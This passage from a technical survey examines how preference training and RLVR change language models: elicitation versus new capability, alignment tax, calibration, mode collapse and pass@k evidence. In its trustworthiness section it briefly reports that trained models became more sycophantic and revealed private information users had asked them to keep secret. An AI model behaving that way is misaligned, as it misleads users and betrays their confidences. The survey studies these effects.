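The percentages can also make a large change sound small. DeepSeek-R1-Zero has 671 billion parameters, so the 14% that visibly changed come to about 94 billion. Training supplied at most 5.3 million bits of reward, so nearly 18,000 weights changed for every bit. The commenter was right that a tiny share of the information can produce a much larger share of the weight change.

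Training can change a model's behaviour a lot by changing only a few weights. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters closed up to half the performance gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. Training a few thousand to a few tens of thousands closed 95% of it. This fits the view that training mostly brings out capabilities the pretrained model already has, but it also means that the number of weights changed is not a good measure of how much the model's behaviour has changed.

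### Measuring elicitation and teaching

Bits of reward and changed weights may not show whether training elicited an existing capability or created a new one. A measure based on how quickly the model learns might work better. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) proposes one for supervised fine-tuning, and calls the creation of a new capability "teaching".

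The measure uses the model's loss on each training example before it has trained on that example. This loss, in bits, is how surprised the model was by the correct answer. Add the losses up over the first pass through $n$ examples, then subtract what $n$ new examples would cost the finished model:

$$\mathrm{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta_{i-1}; x_i, y_i) - n \cdot L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*)$$

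Here $\ell(\theta_{i-1}; x_i, y_i)$ is the loss on example $i$ just before training on it, and $L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*)$ is the finished model's average loss on new examples. The difference, called the excess description length (EDL), is the information the model absorbed from the training data and can use on new examples. If the labels are random, the model may memorise them, but it gets no better at predicting new ones and the EDL is about zero.

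Suppose we fine-tune two models on 1,000 multiple-choice questions with four options each. Both start by guessing, with a loss of 2 bits per question, and finish at 0.2 bits. One model's loss falls steadily over the first 20 questions and then stays at 0.2. Its loss over those 20 averages 0.9 bits above its final level, so its EDL is 18 bits. The other model's loss falls steadily over all 1,000, so its EDL is 900 bits. Both improved by the same amount, but the first needed a fiftieth of the information, which suggests that it already had the ability and only had to learn to use it on these questions.

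Donoway and colleagues expect elicitation and teaching to differ as the dataset grows. In elicitation, each extra example adds less than the one before. In teaching, the EDL per example may rise for a while, because the model has to learn several parts of a skill before it can use any of them well. The results they report from a companion study on arithmetic and reasoning tasks fit this pattern. After they taught a model multiplication, a later task that had looked like teaching began to look like elicitation, and the information it needed fell by a factor of 10 to 100.

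The paper also explains how a single example can change behaviour so much. The answer to "What is 2 + 2?" could be "4", "a simple addition problem" or "2 × 2". A model that can already give all three answers may need only one example to learn which kind to give.

Donoway and colleagues go too far when they suggest that a yes-or-no label can supply many bits on average. If 1,024 rules are equally likely and only one of them predicts "yes", then a "yes" identifies the rule and supplies 10 bits. But a "yes" would come up only once in 1,024 times, so the label supplies about 0.01 bits on average. The same arithmetic limits RLVR, because a model can learn a lot from a rare success only after it has produced one.

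EDL also has limits, since it depends on the training algorithm and learning the format of an answer can look like learning the skill. It does not yet apply to RLHF or RLVR, because Donoway and colleagues defined it for training on fixed examples with known answers. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own attempts, so the data it trains on next depends on what it has already learned.

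## How preference training affects general ability and variety

Training a model to please raters can also change how well it does things that nobody rated. If preference training only shapes how a model uses abilities it got from pretraining, these side effects should be small or easy to reverse. Test scores alone can't show whether they are, because a model with a lower score may have lost the ability or may still have it but rarely use it for that kind of prompt.

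### Losses on standard tests

OpenAI found losses in its first general assistant. Ouyang and colleagues ran their models on public benchmarks, and the version trained with RLHF alone did worse than GPT-3 on several of them. They called this an "alignment tax". These are the scores out of 100 for the models with 175 billion parameters, when the prompt included some worked examples:

| Test | GPT-3 | SFT | RLHF | RLHF with pretraining text |
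|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD v2 (questions about a passage) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP (questions that need counting or comparing) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French to English translation | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| RTE (whether a conclusion follows from a passage) | 61.4 | 70.0 | 71.1 | 76.5 |

RLHF lost more than SFT on the first three tests. *RL's Razor* claims that reinforcement learning tends to stay close to the starting model, which seems to conflict with this result.

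The last column shows the results of OpenAI's remedy. For every response the model wrote during reinforcement learning, OpenAI also trained it on eight samples of the original pretraining text, using the ordinary next-token loss. This restored most of the lost performance, and contractors liked the resulting assistant about as much as the one trained without this step. The new assistant still scored below GPT-3 on DROP and translation, and on SQuAD when the prompt contained no examples (59.9 against 64.3).

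A stronger KL penalty worked less well. In tests on the smallest model, OpenAI raised the penalty to 100 times its usual value and measured divergence from GPT-3 itself. Scores on SQuAD and DROP never fully recovered, and the reward fell sharply. A likely reason is that the penalty compares the policy with GPT-3 only on responses to the training prompts, which were mostly customers' requests. The policy can stay close to GPT-3 on those prompts and still drift on others, which the optimists' second premise does not account for.

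The DROP scores also suggest that some of the apparent loss was not a loss of ability. Without worked examples, GPT-3 scored 27.5 and the SFT model only 15.8. With four example passages in the prompt, the SFT model scored 35.9, slightly above GPT-3's 35.3, so it could evidently still do the task. DROP marks an answer by its word overlap with a short reference answer. If the reference is "25 to 44", a correct answer in a full sentence may get less than half marks, and the examples show the model which format to use. Examples also raised the RLHF model's score, from 13.1 to 27.8, but it was still 7.5 points behind GPT-3. That gap could be lost ability or a habit that four examples were too few to overcome.

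OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) found that RLHF barely changed GPT-4's average exam score. On the multiple-choice parts of a set of school and professional exams, the base model averaged 73.7% and the RLHF model 74.0%. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4's ability on exams came mainly from pretraining. However, the average could stay nearly the same if scores rose on some exams and fell on others, and multiple-choice questions don't test whether a model writes or translates as well as before.

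Both comparisons are of older models. Current assistants have usually also had reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), so their scores can't show the effect of preference training alone.

### Effects on trustworthiness

Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024), in *More RLHF, More Trust?*, measured the effects of each training stage separately. They used four open models with 1.4 billion to 7 billion parameters and about 100,000 comparisons from Anthropic's public dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness. They first trained each model with SFT on the preferred responses, then trained one copy with PPO, the usual RLHF algorithm, and another with DPO.

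| What they measured | Change after all training | Stage mainly responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic language | No clear change | SFT raised it slightly; PPO and DPO lowered it |
| Agreement with stereotypes | From under 40% to over 80% | SFT |
| Failure to recognise wrong actions | From 57% to 38% (PPO) or 40% (DPO) | Both stages |
| Accuracy on questions that invite common errors | Down by about a quarter | SFT |
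| Revealing private information | Up by 12% | PPO and DPO |

The toxicity result follows from the data. About 5.7% of the preferred responses were highly toxic, compared with 8.6% of the rejected ones. SFT taught the models to copy the preferred responses, including the toxic ones. Training on the comparisons then pushed the models away from the rejected responses, which were more often highly toxic.

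The results on stereotypes and ethics may both come from the models becoming more inclined to say yes. To test for stereotypes, Li and colleagues asked whether the model agreed with each of 1,152 prejudiced statements and counted how often it said yes. To test ethics, they described 983 wrong actions, asked whether each was against human morality, and counted "no" as a failure. A model more inclined to say yes would do worse on the first test and better on the second, even if its knowledge of both subjects hadn't changed. Li and colleagues themselves suggest that sycophancy caused the rise in stereotyping. They also think that training for helpfulness made the models more willing to reveal a secret when asked, even though the user had just told them to keep it.

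RLHF doesn't always make models less truthful. Li and colleagues found a fall using a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, whose 817 questions people often answer falsely. When Ouyang and colleagues had models answer the same questions in their own words, the share of true answers rose from 28% for GPT-3 to 75% after RLHF. OpenAI also reported large gains for GPT-4. The studies used different models, test formats and training data, and any of these differences could explain the disagreement. OpenAI told its contractors to reward humility about uncertain claims, and such humility may have counted for less in Anthropic's comparisons.

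### Confidence and accuracy

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort $N$ answers into groups $B_m$ of similar confidence, find the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each group, and average the gaps, weighting each by the size of its group:

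$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\operatorname{acc}(B_m) - \operatorname{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It is 95% confident about half of them and gets 80% of those right. It is 60% confident about the other half and gets 60% right. The gaps are 0.15 and 0, so the ECE is 0.075.

A low ECE doesn't guarantee that a model's confidence is useful. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) explain in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that a model can bring its ECE close to zero by giving its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer. That confidence doesn't help anyone tell its right answers from its wrong ones. AUROC measures how well confidence separates the two. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A model with the same confidence in every answer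 scores 0.5, and a model whose right answers all have higher confidence than its wrong ones scores 1.

OpenAI tested GPT-4's calibration on multiple-choice questions by comparing the probabilities the model gave to options A to D with its accuracy. The two matched closely before post-training (all the training after pretraining) but much less well afterwards. Average exam scores barely changed, so GPT-4 seems to have kept its knowledge while its probabilities became a worse guide to when it was right.

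Reinforcement learning encourages overconfidence. Suppose a base model gives three possible answers probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, and these are the true chances that each is correct. If it samples answers in those proportions, it will be right 46% of the time, but if it always gives the first answer, it will be right 60% of the time. A reward for correct answers therefore pushes the first answer's probability towards 100%, whereas the next-token loss is lowest when the probabilities are accurate. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) also concludes from theory that SFT gives well-calibrated confidence, while PPO, DPO and GRPO (an algorithm common in RLVR) produce overconfidence.

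Sometimes the damage is easy to undo. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) found that an RLHF model looked badly calibrated, but that adjusting its temperature largely fixed this. Raising the temperature makes a model's probabilities more even. If training raised each of the three probabilities above to the power of 2.5 and rescaled them, they would become 84%, 15% and 1%. The model would still favour the same answer, but would give it a probability of 84% when it was right 60% of the time. A temperature of 2.5, which the researchers used on all their tests, would restore the original probabilities. They warned that heavier training might distort the probabilities in ways that temperature can't correct.

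Later work has tried other repairs:

- *Know When You’re Wrong* proposes another round of SFT on the model's own outputs after reinforcement learning. SFT raised the average AUROC from 0.81 to 0.88 in its experiments.
- *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) compared repairs on four open models with about 7 billion or 8 billion parameters. DPO models had the worst calibration, and fine-tuning designed to correct it worked better than adjusting the temperature.
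- *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) uses the base model to correct the confidence of the trained one, without changing any weights.

Some loss of calibration in the token probabilities may be intended. An assistant that thinks a claim is 80% likely should say "probably" every time, rather than "yes" in 80% of its replies and "no" in the rest. The word "probably" then has a probability near 100%, and its meaning conveys the uncertainty. *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) tested five assistants, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, by asking them to state their confidence. GPT-4's stated figures were considerably better calibrated than its token probabilities, even after a temperature correction.

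A chat model's answers can still depend too much on how a question is worded. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) compared the base and chat versions of Llama 2 and found that rewording a question changed the chat model's answers more than the base model's. The chat version had gone through both SFT and RLHF, so this comparison can't show which one caused the difference.

It is hard to know how well current assistants are calibrated. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results in the public reports on nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. They also cite Kalai and colleagues' argument that most benchmarks reward bluffing, because "I don't know" scores zero, the same as a wrong answer. Developers who train for high benchmark scores may therefore encourage overconfidence even without human raters.

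### How researchers measured variety

In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) compared SFT, best-of-16 sampling and RLHF. They trained models with 7 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using a KL coefficient of 0.05 for RLHF. They also tested ready-made models that follow general instructions. They used GPT-4 to evaluate response quality.

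RLHF models did better than SFT models on both familiar and new kinds of input. On summaries, however, RLHF, SFT and best-of-16 all lost about the same amount of quality when the inputs changed from Reddit posts to news articles. RLHF kept its quality clearly better than SFT only on the hardest change, when the inputs became instructions with several steps that build on one another. Best-of-16 did better than RLHF on summaries but worse on instructions.

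To measure variety, the researchers took 500 posts and sampled 16 summaries of each at a temperature of 1. They used three measures, because two summaries can differ in wording, in meaning or in what they claim:

- **Wording.** They counted the distinct sequences of one to five words, with a correction for length. "Man quits after argument" and "Employee resigns following dispute" share no words, so they count as completely different.
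- **Meaning.** A separate model turned each summary into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the score was one minus the average similarity between these lists. The two summaries above would count as nearly the same.
- **Logic.** Another model judged whether sentences from different summaries contradicted or implied one another. "He should apologise" and "He should not apologise" have similar wording but contradict each other, so they raise this score.

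Summaries of the same post were much less varied in wording and meaning after RLHF than after SFT, though the logical measure showed no real difference. Kirk and colleagues found that summaries of different posts were also less varied after RLHF, but by a much smaller margin. Best-of-16 used the same reward model and kept about as much variety across posts as SFT, or more, so the reward model alone can't explain the loss. They took the lower variety across posts as evidence that RLHF makes a model write in a particular style whatever the input.

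The evidence is narrower than the paper's title suggests. The researchers found no meaningful difference in variety for the models that follow general instructions. They suspected that their measures, which suit short texts, did not work well on these models' longer responses.

They also tried to recover the lost variety with a larger KL penalty. In theory, the best policy should then be closer to the SFT model and more varied. Instead, both quality and variety fell, so training evidently didn't reach that policy.

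### The mode-collapse correction

Researchers call a severe loss of variety "mode collapse". The term became popular for language models through Conjecture's *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), which originally had "due to RLHF" in its title. It described strange behaviour in text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model based on GPT-3. When asked "Are bugs real?", the model repeatedly replied, in nearly the same words, that there was no single answer. It often assigned a probability above 99% to a single next token.

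When asked for a random number from 0 to 100, the base model spread its choices fairly evenly, with a slight preference for 42. Text-davinci-002 strongly preferred 97. With other wordings its favourite changed, and the favourite's probability ranged from about 10% to 70%. The model also tended to return to its usual text after an interruption. *Mysteries of mode collapse* reports that when part of a reply about bugs was changed, the model often still reached almost the same final sentence.

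OpenAI had not trained text-davinci-002 with RLHF. The author learned this after publishing *Mysteries of mode collapse*, removed RLHF from its title, and posted a correction, *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*. OpenAI later explained that it had used SFT on examples written by people and on model outputs that raters had given the top score. Some of those outputs may have come from models trained with RLHF, so RLHF may have contributed indirectly.

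*RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, a follow-up post, found more collapse in text-davinci-002 than in RLHF models, and some cases where an RLHF model's outputs were more varied than the base model's. A commenter on the post had the opposite impression, that text-davinci-003, which did receive RLHF, was more collapsed than text-davinci-002. Neither comparison isolates the effect of RLHF, because OpenAI trained these models on data that outsiders couldn't inspect.

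RLHF can cause collapse when developers apply too much of it. *Mysteries of mode collapse* also describes an over-optimised summarisation model from OpenAI's earlier research, which summarised post after post with the same template and repeated the same spelling mistakes. But SFT on highly rated text can evidently produce similar behaviour, so repetition in an assistant doesn't prove that reinforcement learning caused it.

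### A preference for familiar text

The raters themselves may be part of the cause. *Verbalized Sampling* (2025) attributes some of the loss of variety to people's preference for familiar text. The formula for the best policy shows how a mild preference could have a large effect. Suppose the reward is a response's real quality $q(y)$ plus a small bonus for how likely the response was under the reference model:

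$$r(y) = q(y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$$

Substituting this into the formula gives

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\,1 + \alpha/\beta}\; e^{q(y)/\beta}$$

With the invented values $\alpha = 0.15$ and $\beta = 0.1$, a response that was ten times as likely under the reference model as an equally good one gets a bonus about 0.35 points higher. Under the Bradley-Terry model, raters would prefer it only 59% of the time. But the exponent is 2.5, so training would change the probabilities of three equally good metaphors from 60%, 30% and 10% to 84%, 15% and 1%. Sampling at a temperature of 2.5 would undo this sharpening. One small bias could therefore reduce both calibration and variety, though real training has other influences.

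Besides repetition within one model, *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reports that different models give similar answers to open-ended requests. Raters with similar tastes could cause this, but so could similar pretraining text or training on other models' outputs.

### Lost or only rarely sampled

Researchers can't tell from an ordinary sample whether a type of response has disappeared or only become rare. Suppose a certain kind of story makes up 5% of a base model's replies and 0.1% of an assistant's. A sample of sixteen replies would include at least one such story 56% of the time for the base model, but only 1.6% for the assistant. The variety measures that Kirk and colleagues used would give nearly the same result for this drop as for a complete loss, although a user who asked directly for that kind of story might still get one.

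Raising the temperature improved calibration, but it didn't make text-davinci-002's replies usefully varied. At a temperature of 1.4 the replies hardly changed, and at 1.9 they became nonsense. So training had done more than sharpen every probability by the same amount. Reasonable alternatives were usually still among the model's most likely words, but their probabilities were close to zero, and a higher temperature made nonsense more likely too.

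Changing the prompt worked better. When the prompt had text-davinci-002 imitate a Python program that generated random numbers, its choices became fairly even, and more even than the base model's with the same prompt. The model could still produce varied numbers but didn't do so in a question-and-answer format. Worked examples had a similar effect for the SFT model on DROP.

If no prompt helps, researchers can draw many more samples and see whether a correct answer ever appears, which is the idea behind pass@k. They can also retrain the model briefly and see how few examples it needs to recover the skill, which is the idea behind Donoway and colleagues' measure. OpenAI's remedy for InstructGPT, mixing in pretraining text, kept the scores from falling during training, so it doesn't show whether a model trained without that text could have recovered them afterwards.

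## Whether reinforcement learning adds capability or brings out what was there

Nearly all the evidence on whether reinforcement learning adds capability comes from RLVR on mathematics and code, in open models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. Researchers use these tasks because a program can check thousands of answers. They use small open models because they can sample from them before and after training with little compute.

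These experiments can't settle the question for RLHF. A request for career ideas has no correct answer, so nobody can count how many attempts a base model needs to get it right. Still, RLVR often has long runs, accurate rewards and little or no KL penalty, so it should have a better chance of creating abilities than a typical RLHF run. If RLVR mostly brings out what the base model could already do, preference training probably does too, but evidence that RLVR creates abilities would be only weak evidence that RLHF does.

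### Many attempts at the same problem

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt, its pass@k on that problem is $1 - (1-p)^k$. With $p = 2\%$, pass@1 is 2% and pass@100 is 87%. Researchers don't know $p$, so they draw $n$ answers, count the $c$ correct ones, and calculate

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

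The fraction is the chance that $k$ answers picked at random from the $n$ are all wrong. The score on a test is the average over its problems.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared base models with their RLVR versions in this way, across several model families and training algorithms. The trained models did much better at $k = 1$, but as $k$ grew, the base models often caught up and in some cases overtook them. During one training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 fell.

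Both can happen at once, as in a hypothetical test where half the problems are easy and half are hard. The base model solves easy problems 40% of the time and hard ones 2% of the time. Training raises its success rate to 80% on the easy problems but lowers it to 0.1% on the hard ones.

| $k$ | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21% | 40% |
| 4 | 47% | 50% |
| 16 | 64% | 51% |
| 256 | 99.7% | 61% |

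The trained model is the better choice for a user who wants one answer, but the base model is better for someone with a reliable checker and plenty of computing power.

The training objective doesn't require this loss. With a pass/fail reward, the best policy is the filtered model, which solves every problem that the base model ever solves, so its pass@k can't be lower at any $k$. The loss must therefore come from how training works in practice. One likely cause is that GRPO gets no learning signal from a problem the model always fails, while updates from other problems still change how the model answers that problem. The result resembles the loss of variety that Kirk and colleagues found in summaries after RLHF.

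Yue and colleagues tried two changes to the training. Raising the number of training attempts per problem from 8 to 32 helped slightly, but the base model still scored higher when both models were given enough attempts in testing. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.001 left pass@1 about the same but made pass@128 much lower, although the optimists might have expected the penalty to preserve what the base model could do.

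Large values of $k$ can also make a base model look more capable than it is. If the answer to a competition problem is a whole number from 0 to 999, random guessing finds it within 256 attempts 23% of the time. On a question with four options, 16 random guesses include the right answer 99% of the time. Because of this, Yue and colleagues checked the reasoning behind a sample of the base models' correct answers, so guessing is unlikely to explain the whole result.

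*Toward Scientific Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) reports a different pattern. Three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, trained by reinforcement learning on material from expert discussions, stayed clearly ahead of their starting models at up to 16 attempts ($k = 16$). With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the gap narrowed. The paper takes the wide gap in the larger models as a sign of new reasoning patterns. Sixteen attempts are too few to support that, because a starting model that needs fifty attempts to solve a problem would look the same as one that could never solve it.

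### Getting the gain without training

If training only brings out ability, a better way of sampling the base model should bring it out too. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) tested this with power sampling, which aims to draw whole responses in proportion to $p(y)^{\alpha}$, where $p(y)$ is a response's probability under the base model. With the paper's setting of $\alpha = 4$, a response that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely. Concentrating probability on responses that were already likely is called distribution sharpening.

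Lowering the temperature also sharpens a model's choices, but one token at a time. Suppose opening A has a 40% chance and leads to one solution, while opening B has a 60% chance and leads to three solutions, each with an overall chance of 20%. At a temperature of 1/4, the model picks B 84% of the time, because B is the more likely opening. Power sampling sharpens the probabilities of complete solutions, and the most likely solution begins with A, so it picks A 84% of the time. It therefore favours an opening with one strong continuation over an opening with several weaker ones.

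Nobody can list every possible response and compute its share, so Karan and Du approximate the distribution by rewriting. The model first writes 192 tokens. The algorithm then picks a random point in the text so far, has the model rewrite everything after it, and uses a rule based on the two versions' probabilities to choose which to keep. It does this ten times before the model writes the next 192 tokens. The method uses no reward or answer key, but it needs almost nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

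These are the scores for two base models and a GRPO-trained version of each. The GRPO training used problems from the same source as MATH500, a set of competition mathematics problems. HumanEval tests programming, which was not part of that training.

| Model and test | Base | Low temperature | Power sampling | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH500 | 49.6% | 69.0% | 74.8% | 78.5% |
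| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval | 32.9% | 51.2% | 57.3% | 53.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH500 | 49.8% | 62.8% | 70.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HumanEval | 32.9% | 52.4% | 62.2% | 56.1% |

On mathematics, power sampling achieved about 86% of GRPO's gain, and on programming it did better than GRPO. Lowering the temperature alone achieved 67% of GRPO's mathematics gain in one model and 54% in the other. So a large part of GRPO's effect on these models appears to be making their answers less random. Karan and Du also found that power sampling kept its advantage over GRPO as $k$ grew, and that its pass@k on MATH500 ended level with the base model's.

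The third model, Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, had already received instruction training. GRPO hardly improved its performance in mathematics and lowered its HumanEval score from 21.3% to 13.4%, while power sampling raised that score to 73.2%. The gap is probably due more to a poor training run than to anything general about reinforcement learning.

Some gains come mostly from learning to put answers in the required format. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, another instruction-trained model, for 600 steps. The model earned the reward only if it gave the right answer inside a particular wrapper, such as a pair of answer tags. Its score under that rule rose from 5.0% to 17.5%. The share of responses with a valid wrapper rose from 9.2% to 53.3%, but the share with the right answer in any format rose only from 27.5%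 to 30.8%, well within the margin of error.

To see what had changed inside the model, the researchers trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's internal activity into features that people can often interpret. They used the same autoencoder on all 13 saved versions of the model to follow each feature through training. Features for arithmetic symbols, mathematical formatting and breaks between steps grew stronger, while features for connecting phrases and for the people, objects and units in the problems weakened. When the researchers added the strengthened features directly to the starting model's activity, its score under the reward's rule rose to 19.2%, about the same as after training.

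Du and colleagues then examined problems that a model solved only after training. They used Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a true base model, and GSM8K, a set of school word problems. The trained model solved 29 problems that the base model got wrong when it always chose the most likely next token. When they drew 64 answers to each of these problems from the base model, it solved all 29 at least once.

The base model solved these problems in 23.5% of single attempts, and it solved 91% of them within 16 attempts. The test therefore shows only that training made the model reliable on school problems it already solved about a quarter of the time. The sample of 29 problems is also small. If there were a tenth of all such problems that the base model could never solve, a sample of that size would still include none of them about 5% of the time.

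On harder problems, prompting seems to recover less of the gain from training. In another comparison by Du and colleagues, adding worked examples to the prompt raised the base model's score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, from 39.6% to 74.8%. The trained model scored 76.0% without examples. On MATH-500, a set of harder competition problems, worked examples raised the base model's score from 36.0% to 45.2%, while the trained model scored 61.4%. Prompting therefore achieved 97% of the trained model's gain on the school problems but only 36% on the competition problems. Training might still have produced the rest of that gain by bringing out abilities the base model already had, but the prompting results don't show this.

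### Evidence that training adds something

Most of the runs that showed little new ability were short. *ProRL* (Liu and colleagues, 2025) argued that prolonged reinforcement learning can expand the range of problems a model can solve, and Du and colleagues cite it as evidence against the view that training only sharpens existing abilities.

Their own longer run offers some support. Training had appeared to reach its limit because a schedule had gradually reduced the size of the updates. When they continued for 2,000 steps with a constant learning rate, accuracy, counting correct answers in any format, rose from 30.0% to 40.8%. Formatting still changed more, with the share of responses that had valid wrappers rising from 10.8% to 98.3%.

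The margins of error in the paper's steering tests imply that those tests used 120 questions. If this test used as many, the gain would be 13 more correct answers, which is suggestive but could be partly luck. The gain is also in single-attempt accuracy, so it doesn't show that the starting model couldn't have solved those questions with more attempts.

The same paper contains a hint that training changes how a model computes. Du and colleagues found a small group of features involved in arithmetic, and removing them from the trained model cut its GSM8K accuracy from 35.8% to 24.2%. If training had only turned these features up, forcing them on in the base model should have reproduced most of the improvement, but the best attempt recovered about 6 percentage points of a 34-point gain. The features stayed active throughout a solution in the trained model but faded in the base model as it wrote.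 Training had apparently improved the model's ability to keep a calculation going, and adding a fixed signal to the base model did not reproduce that.

*Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie, 2026) compared sharpening with a task reward, using the same training procedure for both. The task reward was 1 for a correct answer. The sharpening reward was the logarithm of the response's probability under the starting model, so it was higher for responses that model was more likely to produce.

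Training on probability alone improved the models at first, then usually made them much worse. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct started at 58.3% on MATH-500. With this reward, its score peaked at 63.5% but fell to 19.6% by the end of training. With the task reward, its score rose to 66.9% and stayed there.

The collapse occurs because a response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. A careful solution of 100 tokens, each with a probability of 90%, has an overall probability of about 0.003%. A careless answer of five tokens at 20% each is twelve times as likely, at about 0.03%. A policy trained to maximise probability therefore learns to write very short responses. Training became stable when Mittal and colleagues computed probabilities over a fixed length, which removed the advantage of stopping early. Power sampling avoids the problem partly because it doesn't come close to fully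 optimising its target.

On easier tests, sampling methods did about as well as the task reward. For the same Qwen model on MATH-500, power sampling scored 65.8% and beam search, which looks for a single highly likely response, scored 69.2%. But with a newer model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, both methods did worse than ordinary sampling on much harder recent competition problems. The task reward gave a clear improvement, both at $k = 1$ and at larger values of $k$.

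Suppose a model gives the right answer to a hard problem 30% of the time, one wrong answer 45% of the time and another 25%. Raising these probabilities to the fourth power and rescaling them cuts the right answer's share to 15%, because sharpening increases the share of the most common answer. Training with a task reward can raise the right answer's share towards 100%. Mittal and colleagues therefore have good evidence that RLVR does more than sharpen. But choosing right answers that the model already gives 30% of the time is still elicitation, so their result doesn't show that RLVR creates capabilities. Their models had also received instruction training before the experiment, and Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507's output distribution may already have been so sharp that power sampling could add little.

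Another way to push training beyond familiar answers is to reward novelty. In *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models*, Tuyls, Foster and colleagues (2025) gave each response a bonus for being unlike the others in its group, as measured by the model's internal representation of the text. Ordinary GRPO fell behind the starting model at large $k$, as in the results of Yue and colleagues. With the bonus, the trained model's pass@k matched or exceeded the starting model's at every $k$. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, the model trained with the bonus solved as many problems in 80 attempts as the ordinary GRPO model solved in 256.

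So the loss at large $k$ comes from common training recipes and is not inevitable with reinforcement learning. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) also cites work by Bansal and colleagues in which applying reinforcement learning directly to unfinished pretraining checkpoints improved results at large $k$, while the usual order, with SFT first, tended to sharpen.

### Twenty steps in a row

Much of the disagreement comes from how people count success on long tasks. Suppose a task takes twenty steps, any mistake ruins it, and a model gets each step right 10% of the time. The model completes the task about once in $10^{20}$ attempts. At a million attempts per second, one success would take about three million years. If training raises that 10% to 95%, the model completes the task about 36% of the time, because $0.95^{20} \approx 0.36$.

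The base model already performed each step one time in ten, and training made each step about ten times as likely, which supports the view that training only elicits ability. But the base model would never have finished the whole task, which supports the view that training adds capability. If a new capability means something the base model couldn't do with a practical amount of sampling, then training added the capability to finish the task but only elicited the ability to do each step. The whole task usually matters more for judging what a model could do in the world, because a plan that fails at the second step neither helps nor harms anyone.

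The answer changes if somebody can check each step. The base model can then retry each step until it succeeds, which takes ten attempts on average, and finish the task in about 200 attempts. A formal proof allows such checking and a business negotiation mostly doesn't, so the same base model might be able to complete the proof but not the negotiation, even if the steps were equally difficult.

The example also shows why the improvement may be hard to produce with reinforcement learning. A model that succeeds once in $10^{20}$ attempts will practically never be rewarded for the whole task. Developers can avoid this problem by starting with shorter tasks. At 10% per step, a two-step task succeeds 1% of the time, which is often enough to learn from. Once the model is 50% reliable at each step, it completes five-step tasks 3% of the time, and at 80% it completes ten-step tasks 11% of the time.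 If what it learns carries over from short tasks to long ones, it can eventually do the twenty-step task without first having succeeded at it by luck.

This may be why pass@k studies find so little new ability. If a base model has a 10% chance of getting each of three difficult steps right, it needs about a thousand attempts on average to solve the problem, and 256 attempts solve it 23% of the time. With enough attempts, it can catch up with the trained model on problems like these. With six such steps it needs about a million attempts, so the usual experiments would count the trained model's success as a new capability. AI agents now take far more steps. Over 100 steps, 95% reliability per step gives a success rate of 0.6%, while 99.5% gives 61%.

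In real tasks, steps differ in difficulty and a model that notices its own mistakes can recover from them, so success may fall more slowly with task length than this arithmetic implies. But if a model always makes the same mistake at one step, more attempts won't help.

### Defining what a model can reach

*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (Li and Liu, 2026) proposes a distinction based on a model's "accessible support", the set of behaviours it can practically produce with limited sampling, search and training. Training counts as elicitation if it changes the probabilities of behaviours already in this set, and as creation if it adds new ones.

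Li and Liu derive the idea from free energy, a quantity in physics that balances a system's energy against its disorder. Their version gives each response an energy $E(y)$, which is lower for better responses, and balances it against the KL penalty. For reinforcement learning, the energy is minus the reward, so minimising free energy gives the same best policy as the penalised training objective. For supervised fine-tuning, they set $E(y) = -\beta \log \frac{p_{\text{demo}}(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$, where $p_{\text{demo}}$ is the distribution of the example responses. A response then has low energy if it is more common among the examples than in the model's own output.

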